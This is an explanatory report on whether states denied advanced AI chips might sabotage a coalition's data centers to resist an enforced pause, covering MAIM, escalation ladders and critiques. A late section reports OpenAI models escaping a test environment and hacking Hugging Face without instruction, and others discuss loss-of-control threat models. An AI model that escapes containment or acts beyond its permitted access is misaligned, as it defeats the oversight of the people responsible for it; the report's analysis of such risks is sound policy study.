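# Sabotage of rival AI data centers by states denied chips

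## What an enforced pause is, and why an excluded state might attack data centers

An enforced pause is a halt to frontier AI training (building the most capable new models) that a coalition of states imposes on others by withholding advanced AI chips. The coalition can do this only while it controls the supply of those chips. An excluded state, one outside the coalition that cannot get these chips, has little hope of training a competing model at the same scale. But it may still be able to attack the coalition's data centers with agents, hackers or missiles, and it might threaten to do so to change the coalition's behavior.

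No government has imposed such a pause, but the United States already withholds advanced chips from China, and strategists have debated attacks on data centers since *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) came out. The paper claims that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that expecting sabotage deters states from making one. This idea is known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It was meant for superpowers racing one another, whereas in an enforced pause one side stops the other by cutting off its chips.

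Supporters want a pause because they fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect developers to build it soon without any robust way to control it, and think human extinction is a likely result. They favor a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier systems until the field has good reason to think work can resume safely, which could take decades.

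Their Halt would depend on states agreeing to it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep such an agreement if it were voluntary. Militaries want capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each government would suspect the others of secret work and continue its own. An enforced pause relies on denying states chips instead of getting their consent. This addresses cheating only by states that lack chips, so those with plenty could still cheat.

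### How control of chips could stop training abroad

To train a model, developers run an enormous amount of data through it and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. A single chip would take far too long. Frontier training takes "many thousands of advanced chips", according to Barnett and Scher, and these chips have to exchange partial results constantly. Developers therefore house them close together, with very fast links and enough power to run them all. Running a finished model is easier to spread around, since separate groups of chips can serve separate customers. Training is therefore concentrated at a small number of very large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a government project of this kind would be easy to observe by satellite and vulnerable to attack.

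The need for so many chips also gives leverage to whoever supplies them. A government can copy an algorithm or hire away a researcher, but it has to obtain chips physically. Few places can make the best ones, and Taiwan is central to their production. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which in the nuclear era let the states that secured it enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of the bomb. The comparison fits an enforced pause less well, because they would deny chips above all to terrorists and small pariah states, while a pause might have to deny them to a great power with nuclear weapons and skilled hackers.

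Over the past four years, the United States has built many of the controls that a coalition would need to enforce a pause, although its aim has been to stay ahead in AI, not to stop it. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS tightened controls on chip-making equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and claimed jurisdiction over more items made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

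Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a rule in force since November 19, 2026 limits this. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit applies to the total across linked sites, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its rental among them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It equals the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is well below what a frontier training run needs. The rule also requires factories that fabricate or package certain advanced chips to get a license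 to transfer them when the designer lacks American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A coalition that wanted a pause could use the same tools more strictly. It could refuse every license for an excluded state, lower the limit on rented computing, track chips after sale, and withhold chip-making tools to keep domestic industry from replacing the imports. It could not recall chips it had already delivered.

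Present controls fall far short of this. Chip denial has hampered Chinese training but has not stopped it. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, published two months before the new rule, reports that China remains behind in chip production but has kept narrowing the gap in models.

### What governments have agreed so far

The nearest thing to a coalition is Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the supply chains behind AI. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India, signed a Pax Silica declaration pledging to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, according to the department's account as reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The group is meant to build AI rather than pause it, as its proposed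 working groups on pro-innovation policy and AI adoption show. It also lacks Taiwan, which a coalition would almost certainly need in order to control chip production.

The United States and China have agreed to little more than talks on AI. In September 2026 they settled on a channel for handling AI incidents, and President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's account that the two leaders, meeting in Shenzhen in November, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither this agreement nor the incident channel limits AI training.

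Calls for further action on AI have not become policy. In late November, the UN Secretary-General asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Congress pause advanced AI development in a speech covered by Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

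Some companies have paused voluntarily. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorized internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Each company can reverse its decision, and no state imposed either pause on another state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants slower progress with export controls kept in place, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

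### Two versions of the pause

An enforced pause could be two-sided, with the coalition also stopping its own frontier training, or one-sided, with the coalition stopping only others while it goes on building. Either way, the coalition would keep its chips. Its data centers would still run existing models for customers, and it could switch them back to training if it changed its mind.

A one-sided pause gives the excluded state a clearer reason to attack. Its leaders would watch the coalition's lead widen with no way to catch up, and might expect it to end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals cannot resist. They might also fear an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A government that believed this and could not race might see sabotage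 as its only way to slow the coalition's work.

Even if both sides stop training frontier models, the excluded state will still have reason to suspect the coalition. The excluded state lacks the chips to train, whereas the coalition has only chosen not to and could change its mind. The coalition's breakout time, which is how long it would need to train a new frontier model after deciding to cheat, would be much shorter than the excluded state's.

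While it lasted, a pause that began now would also preserve American companies' lead over Chinese models, which Amodei estimates in the WPXI report is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even his milder proposal to slow the pace met this objection. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argued that a slowdown confined to American labs would handicap them, whereas one that also bound China would freeze the race with the United States in front. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering.

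### The vocabulary of deterrence

In this debate, sabotage means any deliberate disruption of a rival's AI work, from covert action and cyberattacks up to kinetic attacks, which use physical force, such as missile or drone strikes.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a coalition might bury its data centers deep underground so that firing missiles at them would not seem worthwhile. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, as when a state warns that it will hit a rival's ports or power grid if the rival's AI project goes ahead. An excluded state's threat to wreck a training run is mostly deterrence by denial, because the coalition would not get the model it wanted, but losing an expensive data center would also be a punishment.

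A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming a threat later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, argued for preventive nuclear strikes to thwart the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent; the usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Bombing a data center because of what a model trained there might one day do would be preventive, and governments have generally found preventive attacks harder to justify than pre-emptive ones.

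A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. An excluded state might announce that it will attack if the coalition begins an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to preserve it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation.

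### What a threat of sabotage could do to a pause

A threat from an excluded state could act on a pause in three ways.

An excluded state might threaten sabotage to hold the coalition to its own promise. In a two-sided pause, the coalition has also agreed to stop frontier training, but some members might begin to argue for restarting. If the excluded state has said it will disable any site where frontier training resumes, and the coalition believes it, then the coalition would expect a restart to destroy a data center rather than extend its lead. The threat could work only if the excluded state could detect the restart. In a one-sided pause, the coalition has made no promise to stop, so the excluded state would be making a larger demand, that the coalition abandon work already under way.

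The excluded state could instead threaten to attack the data centers unless it is supplied with chips. China already wanted the chip restrictions lifted when its officials met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI, while the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI's use, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех*. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The retaliation observers discussed in that trade dispute was a cut in mineral exports, not sabotage. If a coalition gave in to a threat of sabotage and supplied the chips, it would lose its means of enforcing the pause. Any pause that continued would then require an agreement that the formerly excluded state was willing to sign.

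The threat could instead provoke the coalition into protecting its data centers, and perhaps into striking first. The coalition might harden them, for example by moving them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The coalition might also spread its chips over more and smaller sites so that no single attack did much damage. The excluded state could see either course as preparation to resume training under protection from attack, and as a reason to attack before the work was finished. A coalition that expected such an attack might then strike the missiles and cyber units that threatened its data centers, and an excluded state that foresaw this would have reason to attack even sooner.

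## The case that threats of sabotage restrain both sides

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain rivals instead of provoking them. Their argument concerns superpowers that can each disable the other's AI projects. A state denied chips would have far less for the coalition to disable, which could change the outcome.

### Why a bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage

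The argument starts from the threat that a rival's superintelligence might pose to a state's survival. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could absorb an attack and still strike back, and a rival with superintelligence might take that ability away. In a podcast interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggested that AI might reveal where nuclear submarines are, track mobile missile launchers, or help design a missile defense that works. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the speed at which such a state could invent new weapons would matter more than any single weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

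Even a sincere promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure rivals, because the state making it could still lose control of its system by accident, which would endanger them too. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

The danger could also arrive quickly, through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Hendrycks said in the interview that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers at the time. If an AI system could do their work, the company might run 100,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become permanent, so the proposal is to deter recursion rather than AI progress in general. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give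 rivals time to respond. If superintelligence arrived within days or weeks, as their critic David Abecassis thinks possible, rivals might find out too late.

Some dangerous AI capabilities would give superpowers little reason to attack each other's data centers. Hendrycks regards AI that helps people make biological weapons as mainly a terrorist threat, so the superpowers would have a shared interest in keeping it from spreading.

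Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments that felt threatened would act, and would not need new institutions to do so. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt their technology. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to justify sabotage as self-defense, since in their view the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They admit that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as officials grasp what the technology could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

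A large AI project would also be fairly easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax. A government could not keep the project secret either, because satellites would spot the site and, according to Hendrycks, people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Protecting everything would take money away from the AI project.

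The authors conclude that a government considering a bid for dominance would have to assume that rivals would disable the project before it was finished, leaving it to pay the full cost and get nothing. Hendrycks expects such a government to compete in other ways, such as robotics, drones or chip-making. The likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. The authors think this requires no treaty, only that governments recognize their position.

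That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The owners of a vulnerable data center may not have thought much about sabotage, and fear of an attack will not restrain a leader who does not expect one.

### A description of the present and a policy

According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, meaning that they are vulnerable to sabotage today. Their data centers stand in the open, and the governments that might attack them already have spies, hackers and missiles.

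*Superintelligence Strategy* also urges governments to manage this situation deliberately, which makes MAIM a policy too. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the advocacy group's director, Varun Krovi, described the paper as "a call to action" and urged policymakers to adopt it. If states will sabotage threatening projects anyway, governments can choose only whether the standoff has understood limits. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly reply to several critics that the dangers those critics describe come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

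The paper is inconsistent about how much of this is true now. In its answers to common questions, it says that the regime "may soon exist" and denies that it is advocating attacks. Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview, which came out the same month, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think Chinese officials had been considering the idea. This is a serious qualification because, although the means of sabotage may already exist, deterrence depends on what leaders expect, and by Hendrycks' own account those expectations had not yet formed.

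*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a forecast that great powers will come to fear for their survival and will therefore use force to stop a rival. On this reading, MAIM could prove correct later even if it does not describe the present.

The idea may have since spread among American strategists. In September 2026, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes published a report on what the United States should do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. His options range from sabotage and cyberattack to bombing, which he calls the most dangerous, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But Stokes no longer speaks for the government,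 and his report shows only that an American has considered attacking Chinese data centers. MAIM would restrain China only if Chinese leaders expected such an attack.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe actions that a state can take in a confrontation. The term comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder with five rungs.

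The lowest step is espionage. It does no damage, but a government needs it to decide whether any further step is justified. Hendrycks said in an interview that China can see almost everything American AI companies do, whereas the United States would need to improve its spying on projects abroad.

The next step in escalation is covert sabotage, in which a state secretly degrades a rival's project. The paper compares it to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, because the victim may blame an ordinary fault. But it also weakens the warning, because a government that thinks its training run failed by chance will probably try again.

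An overt cyberattack removes that doubt. The victim knows that someone has attacked the project, so the attack serves as a warning as well as a disruption. The paper favors improving states' ability to carry out such attacks so that they have less need of the fourth rung, a kinetic attack. It describes missile strikes on data centers as possible but probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview.

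The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs work mostly through denial, but wider hostilities work through punishment and could end in nuclear war if both sides have nuclear weapons.

A state would start with one of the less severe steps and escalate only if its rival pressed on. Each step would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further, while leaving the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival who ignored the warnings, refused to negotiate and fortified its sites would have made its intentions plain, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Gradual escalation gives both sides chances to back down, but each refusal strengthens the case for going further.

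### Keeping the standoff stable

The superpowers used the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to help keep nuclear deterrence stable, and Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers will have to make similar efforts. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest version of MAIM needs no new treaties, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

Both sides would first need to understand the escalation ladder in the same way. If each knows the other is ready to disable a dangerous AI project, and roughly what would prompt it to act, a cyberattack on a training run is less likely to look like the start of a general war. This assumes that leaders weigh consequences. Proponents therefore want to stop chip smuggling, to keep large stocks of chips from regimes or extremists whom the threat would not deter.

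They also recommend building large data centers in remote places. Hendrycks compares this to city avoidance in nuclear strategy, under which the superpowers shifted from aiming at each other's cities to aiming at military bases. An attack on a data center in a city, or on infrastructure it shares with a city, would hurt residents and put their government under far more pressure to retaliate.

The paper also advises against hardening data centers. It warns that even rumors of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun, and it suggests formal understandings to rule fortification out. Hendrycks takes a similar view of information security. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he argued that keeping a superpower's spies out of American AI companies would take many years and would require the companies to dismiss many of their foreign researchers or put staff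 through security clearance. It would also make rivals more nervous, because they could no longer see what the companies were doing.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the strategy's call for better security to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Companies would need defenses strong enough to stop a criminal gang yet weak enough to let in Chinese or American intelligence agencies. It is not obvious that such a level of security exists, or that a company could aim for it.

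Other measures would help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Most data centers run services for consumers and businesses, and a state that could not distinguish these from a secret training project might attack the wrong site or all of them. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. It cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

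Inspectors in a data center might learn valuable secrets, so "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests having an AI do part of the inspection. The AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. The paper calls this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would have to trust the AI, and neither would have much reason to trust one that the other had built alone.

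Finally, the paper raises the possibility of joint off-switches, which would let states halt a dangerous project without attacking the site. Using one would be much safer than firing a missile. But a government that accepted one would permanently give its rivals the power to shut down some of its most valuable infrastructure, and would want strong guarantees about when they could use it.

Together, these measures would require a coalition enforcing a pause to leave its data centers exposed to a state it was denying chips, and perhaps to open them to that state's inspectors. Two superpowers might each accept this if the other were equally exposed, but an excluded state would have less exposure to offer in return.

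### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks said in the interview that he chose the name MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, but the two have different triggers. Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate if the other attacks. A state practicing MAIM threatens to stop a rival's project and acts when it judges that the project has become too dangerous, even if it has not been attacked.

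Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The original paper describes it as preventive sabotage, which is often more accurate because a rival might interrupt a training run months or years before the resulting AI could harm anyone.

Because the threat does not rest on retaliation, a state does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it also does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. A developer who expects to lose the project has reason to hold back, whoever might sabotage it.

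Another difference is that nuclear deterrence fails once missiles are launched, while a MAIM standoff could involve frequent sabotage and still count as working. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that an early, limited attack could itself show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate. Threats of sabotage are also easier to believe, because a government risks much less by disrupting a training run than by launching a nuclear weapon.

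MAIM also would not have to last as long as MAD, which Hendrycks and Khoja credit with helping to prevent nuclear war through much of the last century and this one so far. They hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states have built a more verifiable arrangement.

### Why the authors reject a voluntary moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues present deterrence as an alternative to several strategies, including a moratorium. Some supporters of a moratorium would stop AI development immediately. Others would wait until tests showed that a model had a hazardous ability, such as hacking or operating autonomously, and expect the major powers to stop then. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the same test result would also show militaries that the model was worth having.

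A treaty would not solve the problem by itself. They write that it would be "toothless" without verification, and they expect that without the threat of force, some states would break their word and attempt an intelligence recursion. Inspections could reveal that a state was cheating, but the other parties would still need some way to make it stop.

The paper argues equally against racing for a monopoly. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks described an earlier proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. He considered it extremely escalatory and doubted that the United States could count on a large enough lead over China.

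"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a voluntary moratorium would fail. In a two-sided pause, the coalition can enforce compliance by outsiders, but its own compliance is voluntary, since only its word keeps it from training again. An excluded state able to sabotage a restart would provide the missing enforcement. This is the strongest reason to think that MAIM could help sustain a pause.

But MAIM would permit much that a pause would forbid. It is meant to deter bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks assumes that companies will otherwise develop AI as fast as they can. A coalition could break the pause by resuming ordinary frontier training, with human researchers in charge, and still not cross MAIM's red line. To protect the pause, an excluded state would have to threaten sabotage over much less alarming work, and the coalition might reasonably doubt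 that the state would carry out the threat.

### From threats to verified agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja make the more ambitious claim that deterrence would lead states toward cooperation. They argue that governments will not hurry to open their data centers to foreign inspectors without a strong reason, which fear of sabotage would provide. A state that might lose a data center because of a rival's mistaken suspicion would benefit from proving that the site was harmless. The rival would also benefit, since it would no longer have to rely on spies to learn what the site was doing.

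Red lines could start out vague, and better information would then let states agree on more precise ones. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no country seems eager to find out how destructive is sufficient. A threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague, because people disagree about what the word means. States could start with recursion as a red line, use talks and inspections to settle what else they would not tolerate, and agree to stop at earlier points that left a wider margin of safety.

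The two sides might eventually agree to limits, with inspectors to verify compliance and the continuing threat of sabotage to enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and ways to verify where chips are, and they consider early research on these methods promising. They also think deterrence could push reluctant states to join the agreement.

The same process could turn an enforced pause into a negotiated one. A coalition worried about its data centers might offer inspections, and the excluded state might accept them instead of resorting to sabotage. But inspections would confirm only that the coalition had stopped training. They would not give the excluded state chips, or any assurance about how the coalition would later use the chips it had kept.

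History gives this hope limited support. The superpowers negotiated arms control while each remained vulnerable to the other, but the Open Skies Treaty took far longer than Hendrycks and Khoja think AI rivals have. President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, and the Soviet Union refused. Despite decades of mutual vulnerability, countries signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

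Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that cooperation is certain. They write that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". They also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Chip denial could put a state in much the same position.

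Hendrycks and colleagues also don't want the standoff to last forever. They write that if humanity eventually attempts an intelligence recursion, it should do so in a controlled setting, after long preparation and without intense competition. In his interview, Hendrycks suggested that states might accept such a project if it were multilateral and clearly shared the benefits, but he expected this to come much later.

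### What the authors have said in 2026

Hendrycks still writes about AI risk in the newsletter of his Center for AI Safety, although none of its headlines from June to November 2026 mentions MAIM. The August 4 issue, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. It predicts that many more such escapes may follow unless AI development is "deliberately slowed down". The incident makes the fear of losing control more concrete, though the damage was limited and the models were far from superintelligent. It also suggests a new problem for MAIM, because a government might mistake an attack that AI systems launched on their own initiative for deliberate sabotage by a rival.

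In September, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the discussions between Trump and Xi in Washington. The talks are a small step toward the communication that Hendrycks and Khoja called for. Neither government has agreed to inspections, so the talks do not yet test the claim that fear of sabotage leads to verification.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Schmidt said that AI servers used by armed forces are legitimate military targets and need physical hardening, according to a secondhand account in uncutnews.ch's *Algorithmische Kriegsführung ist die Zukunft*. He was speaking of servers that support troops in wartime, while the paper advises against hardening data centers where developers might train superintelligence. But the same buildings could do both jobs, and a rival watching from outside would struggle to tell which one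 the hardening was meant to protect.

Schmidt also said in 2026 that American chip controls had worked for a time but were "largely beginning to not work", and that China was within six months of the United States, according to a transcript quoted in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, a post on the political blog Meaning in History. If he is right, China has an AI program worth protecting, as MAIM assumes, and a coalition would struggle to impose a pause on China by withholding chips.

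## The case that the threat is too weak to deter

Skeptics doubt that fear of sabotage would restrain anyone. A government might never make the threat, its target might take it for a bluff, or the target might believe it and carry on anyway. Each of these failures would also weaken an excluded state's leverage over a coalition.

### What nuclear deterrence has that sabotage may lack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compare MAIM with the nuclear standoff that inspired its name. They ask only whether states will behave as MAIM predicts, not whether they should. They identify seven features of nuclear deterrence and find that four are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

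| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The position with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step obviously calls for a response | Missing |
| The victim can see an attack coming | Developers might hide or disperse their work, and outsiders might misjudge how dangerous it is | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI system could imitate another country's methods or act with no clear operator | Missing |
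| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an advanced AI attack | Doubtful |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage might fail, and the victim could rebuild or train elsewhere | Doubtful |
| Weapons rarely escape their owners' control | Advanced AI might act against its developers' wishes | Doubtful |
| Both sides understand all this | Governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM | Missing |

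Hendrycks and Khoja object that this list judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that MAIM needs neither attribution nor a second strike, which are two of the seven features. In their view, the risk of losing control of AI does not count against MAIM, because it gives rivals another reason to intervene. They add that nuclear deterrence held even when events strained its assumptions, so a missing feature does not prove that MAIM would fail.

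Their reply does not settle whether sabotage works. To deter a rival, a state has to be able to stop the rival's project, or at least convince the rival that it can. One reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that this uncertainty makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The reader thought the problem minor while security is poor and frontier data centers are few, but expected that states would eventually have to deal with it.

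Decision-makers also still lack a shared understanding of MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the main decision-makers believe in it, and warns that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word". An excluded state could reduce this danger by announcing what it would do if the coalition resumed frontier training. The announcement would have to reach several governments and the companies that run the data centers, but they would not have to work out the theory for themselves.

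An excluded state that openly threatened sabotage would also lose the protection of secrecy. If it had promised to wreck any new training run and a run then failed, the coalition would know whom to suspect.

### Retaliation could deter the attacker

The victim of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government planning to disable an American AI project would have to weigh that risk, and a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Retaliation could come within days of an attack, while domination would depend on a technology that might disappoint.

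The United States could exploit this fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its data centers, and hiding its progress so that an attacker would not know when or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed red lines. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their essay accepted that a threat of all-out retaliation could undermine MAIM, and called such a threat "effective hardening".

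Hendrycks and Khoja show that a saboteur does not need the ability to retaliate, but this does not answer the objection, because the victim may still retaliate. One of their examples supports the skeptics. If American hints of a nuclear response have protected the US power grid from cyberattack, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, similar hints might protect data centers.

The retaliation an attacker risks depends on the method. Jacob Stokes, the former American official who considered attacks on Chinese AI, thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar. Delaney takes a similar view in his later review of the debate for IAPS. He describes cyberattacks as already normalized and missile strikes on civilian AI projects as far outside current norms.

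The objection is therefore strong against missiles and weaker against covert or limited cyber sabotage. But the attacks an excluded state could most believably threaten might also be the ones the coalition could most easily recover from.

### Training is normal and bombing is not

Governments now treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM could work only if states came to see a frontier training run, or even the construction of a large data center, as an act of war. Leaders would need great confidence in the power of superintelligence to take that view. Those who thought it might confer only a modest advantage would be unlikely to risk a war over it. Leaders who expected to steal a rival's best model might also see no need to attack, and Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal one.

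The same doubt could lead the target to ignore a sincere threat. Delaney notes in his IAPS review that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a warning about data centers for another bluff. He adds that China could show it was serious by starting with minor sabotage and escalating gradually. Deterrence would then depend on carrying out attacks, which would have been unnecessary if the threat had been fully convincing.

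Norms may change, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Data centers have already become targets in one conflict. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, though it did not carry out a later threat against a Stargate data center there. But those strikes were part of wider hostilities, so they are poor evidence that a state would start a conflict to prevent a training run.

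Neither side of this debate considers how an enforced pause would change the norm. By denying chips to others, a coalition would already have declared frontier training too dangerous to allow. If the coalition then resumed training itself, the excluded state could cite the coalition's own reasons against it. That state would still have to justify an attack on foreign soil, but it would not have to persuade the world that training could be a threat. The objection from existing norms is therefore weaker for an enforced pause than for an open race, and weakest for a two-sided pause, where the coalition would also be breaking its word by resuming.

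### A checklist for deterrence

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests MAIM against general deterrence theory instead of comparing it feature by feature with nuclear weapons. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published that April, he draws on the work of the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr to set out seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. Three of them concern the red line: a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterring state can both monitor it and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat and the government that receives it:

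- **Capability.** The target believes that the deterring state has the technical means to carry out its threat.
- **Will.** The target believes that the deterring state would act despite the costs to itself.
- **Potency.** The threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain.
- **Responsiveness.** The target takes costs and benefits into account when it decides what to do.

In American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan, for example, China is the target, an invasion is the red line, and the threat combines possible military intervention with economic penalties. To be deterred, China has to expect that it would lose more than it would gain by invading, but it does not have to be certain that the United States would fight.

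Abecassis doubts that states are capable of enough sabotage to deter a rival. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a copy saved before the damage. Malicious software meant to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and operators could limit its spread by switching off the power. Missile strikes might also leave too much hardware intact to end an AI project. He expects most attacks to slow a project without stopping it.

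Abecassis finds some support in war games. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, participants playing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted development. He admits the sample is limited. A game also cannot establish how much damage real sabotage would do, because the damage in a game is set by its rules or its referee.

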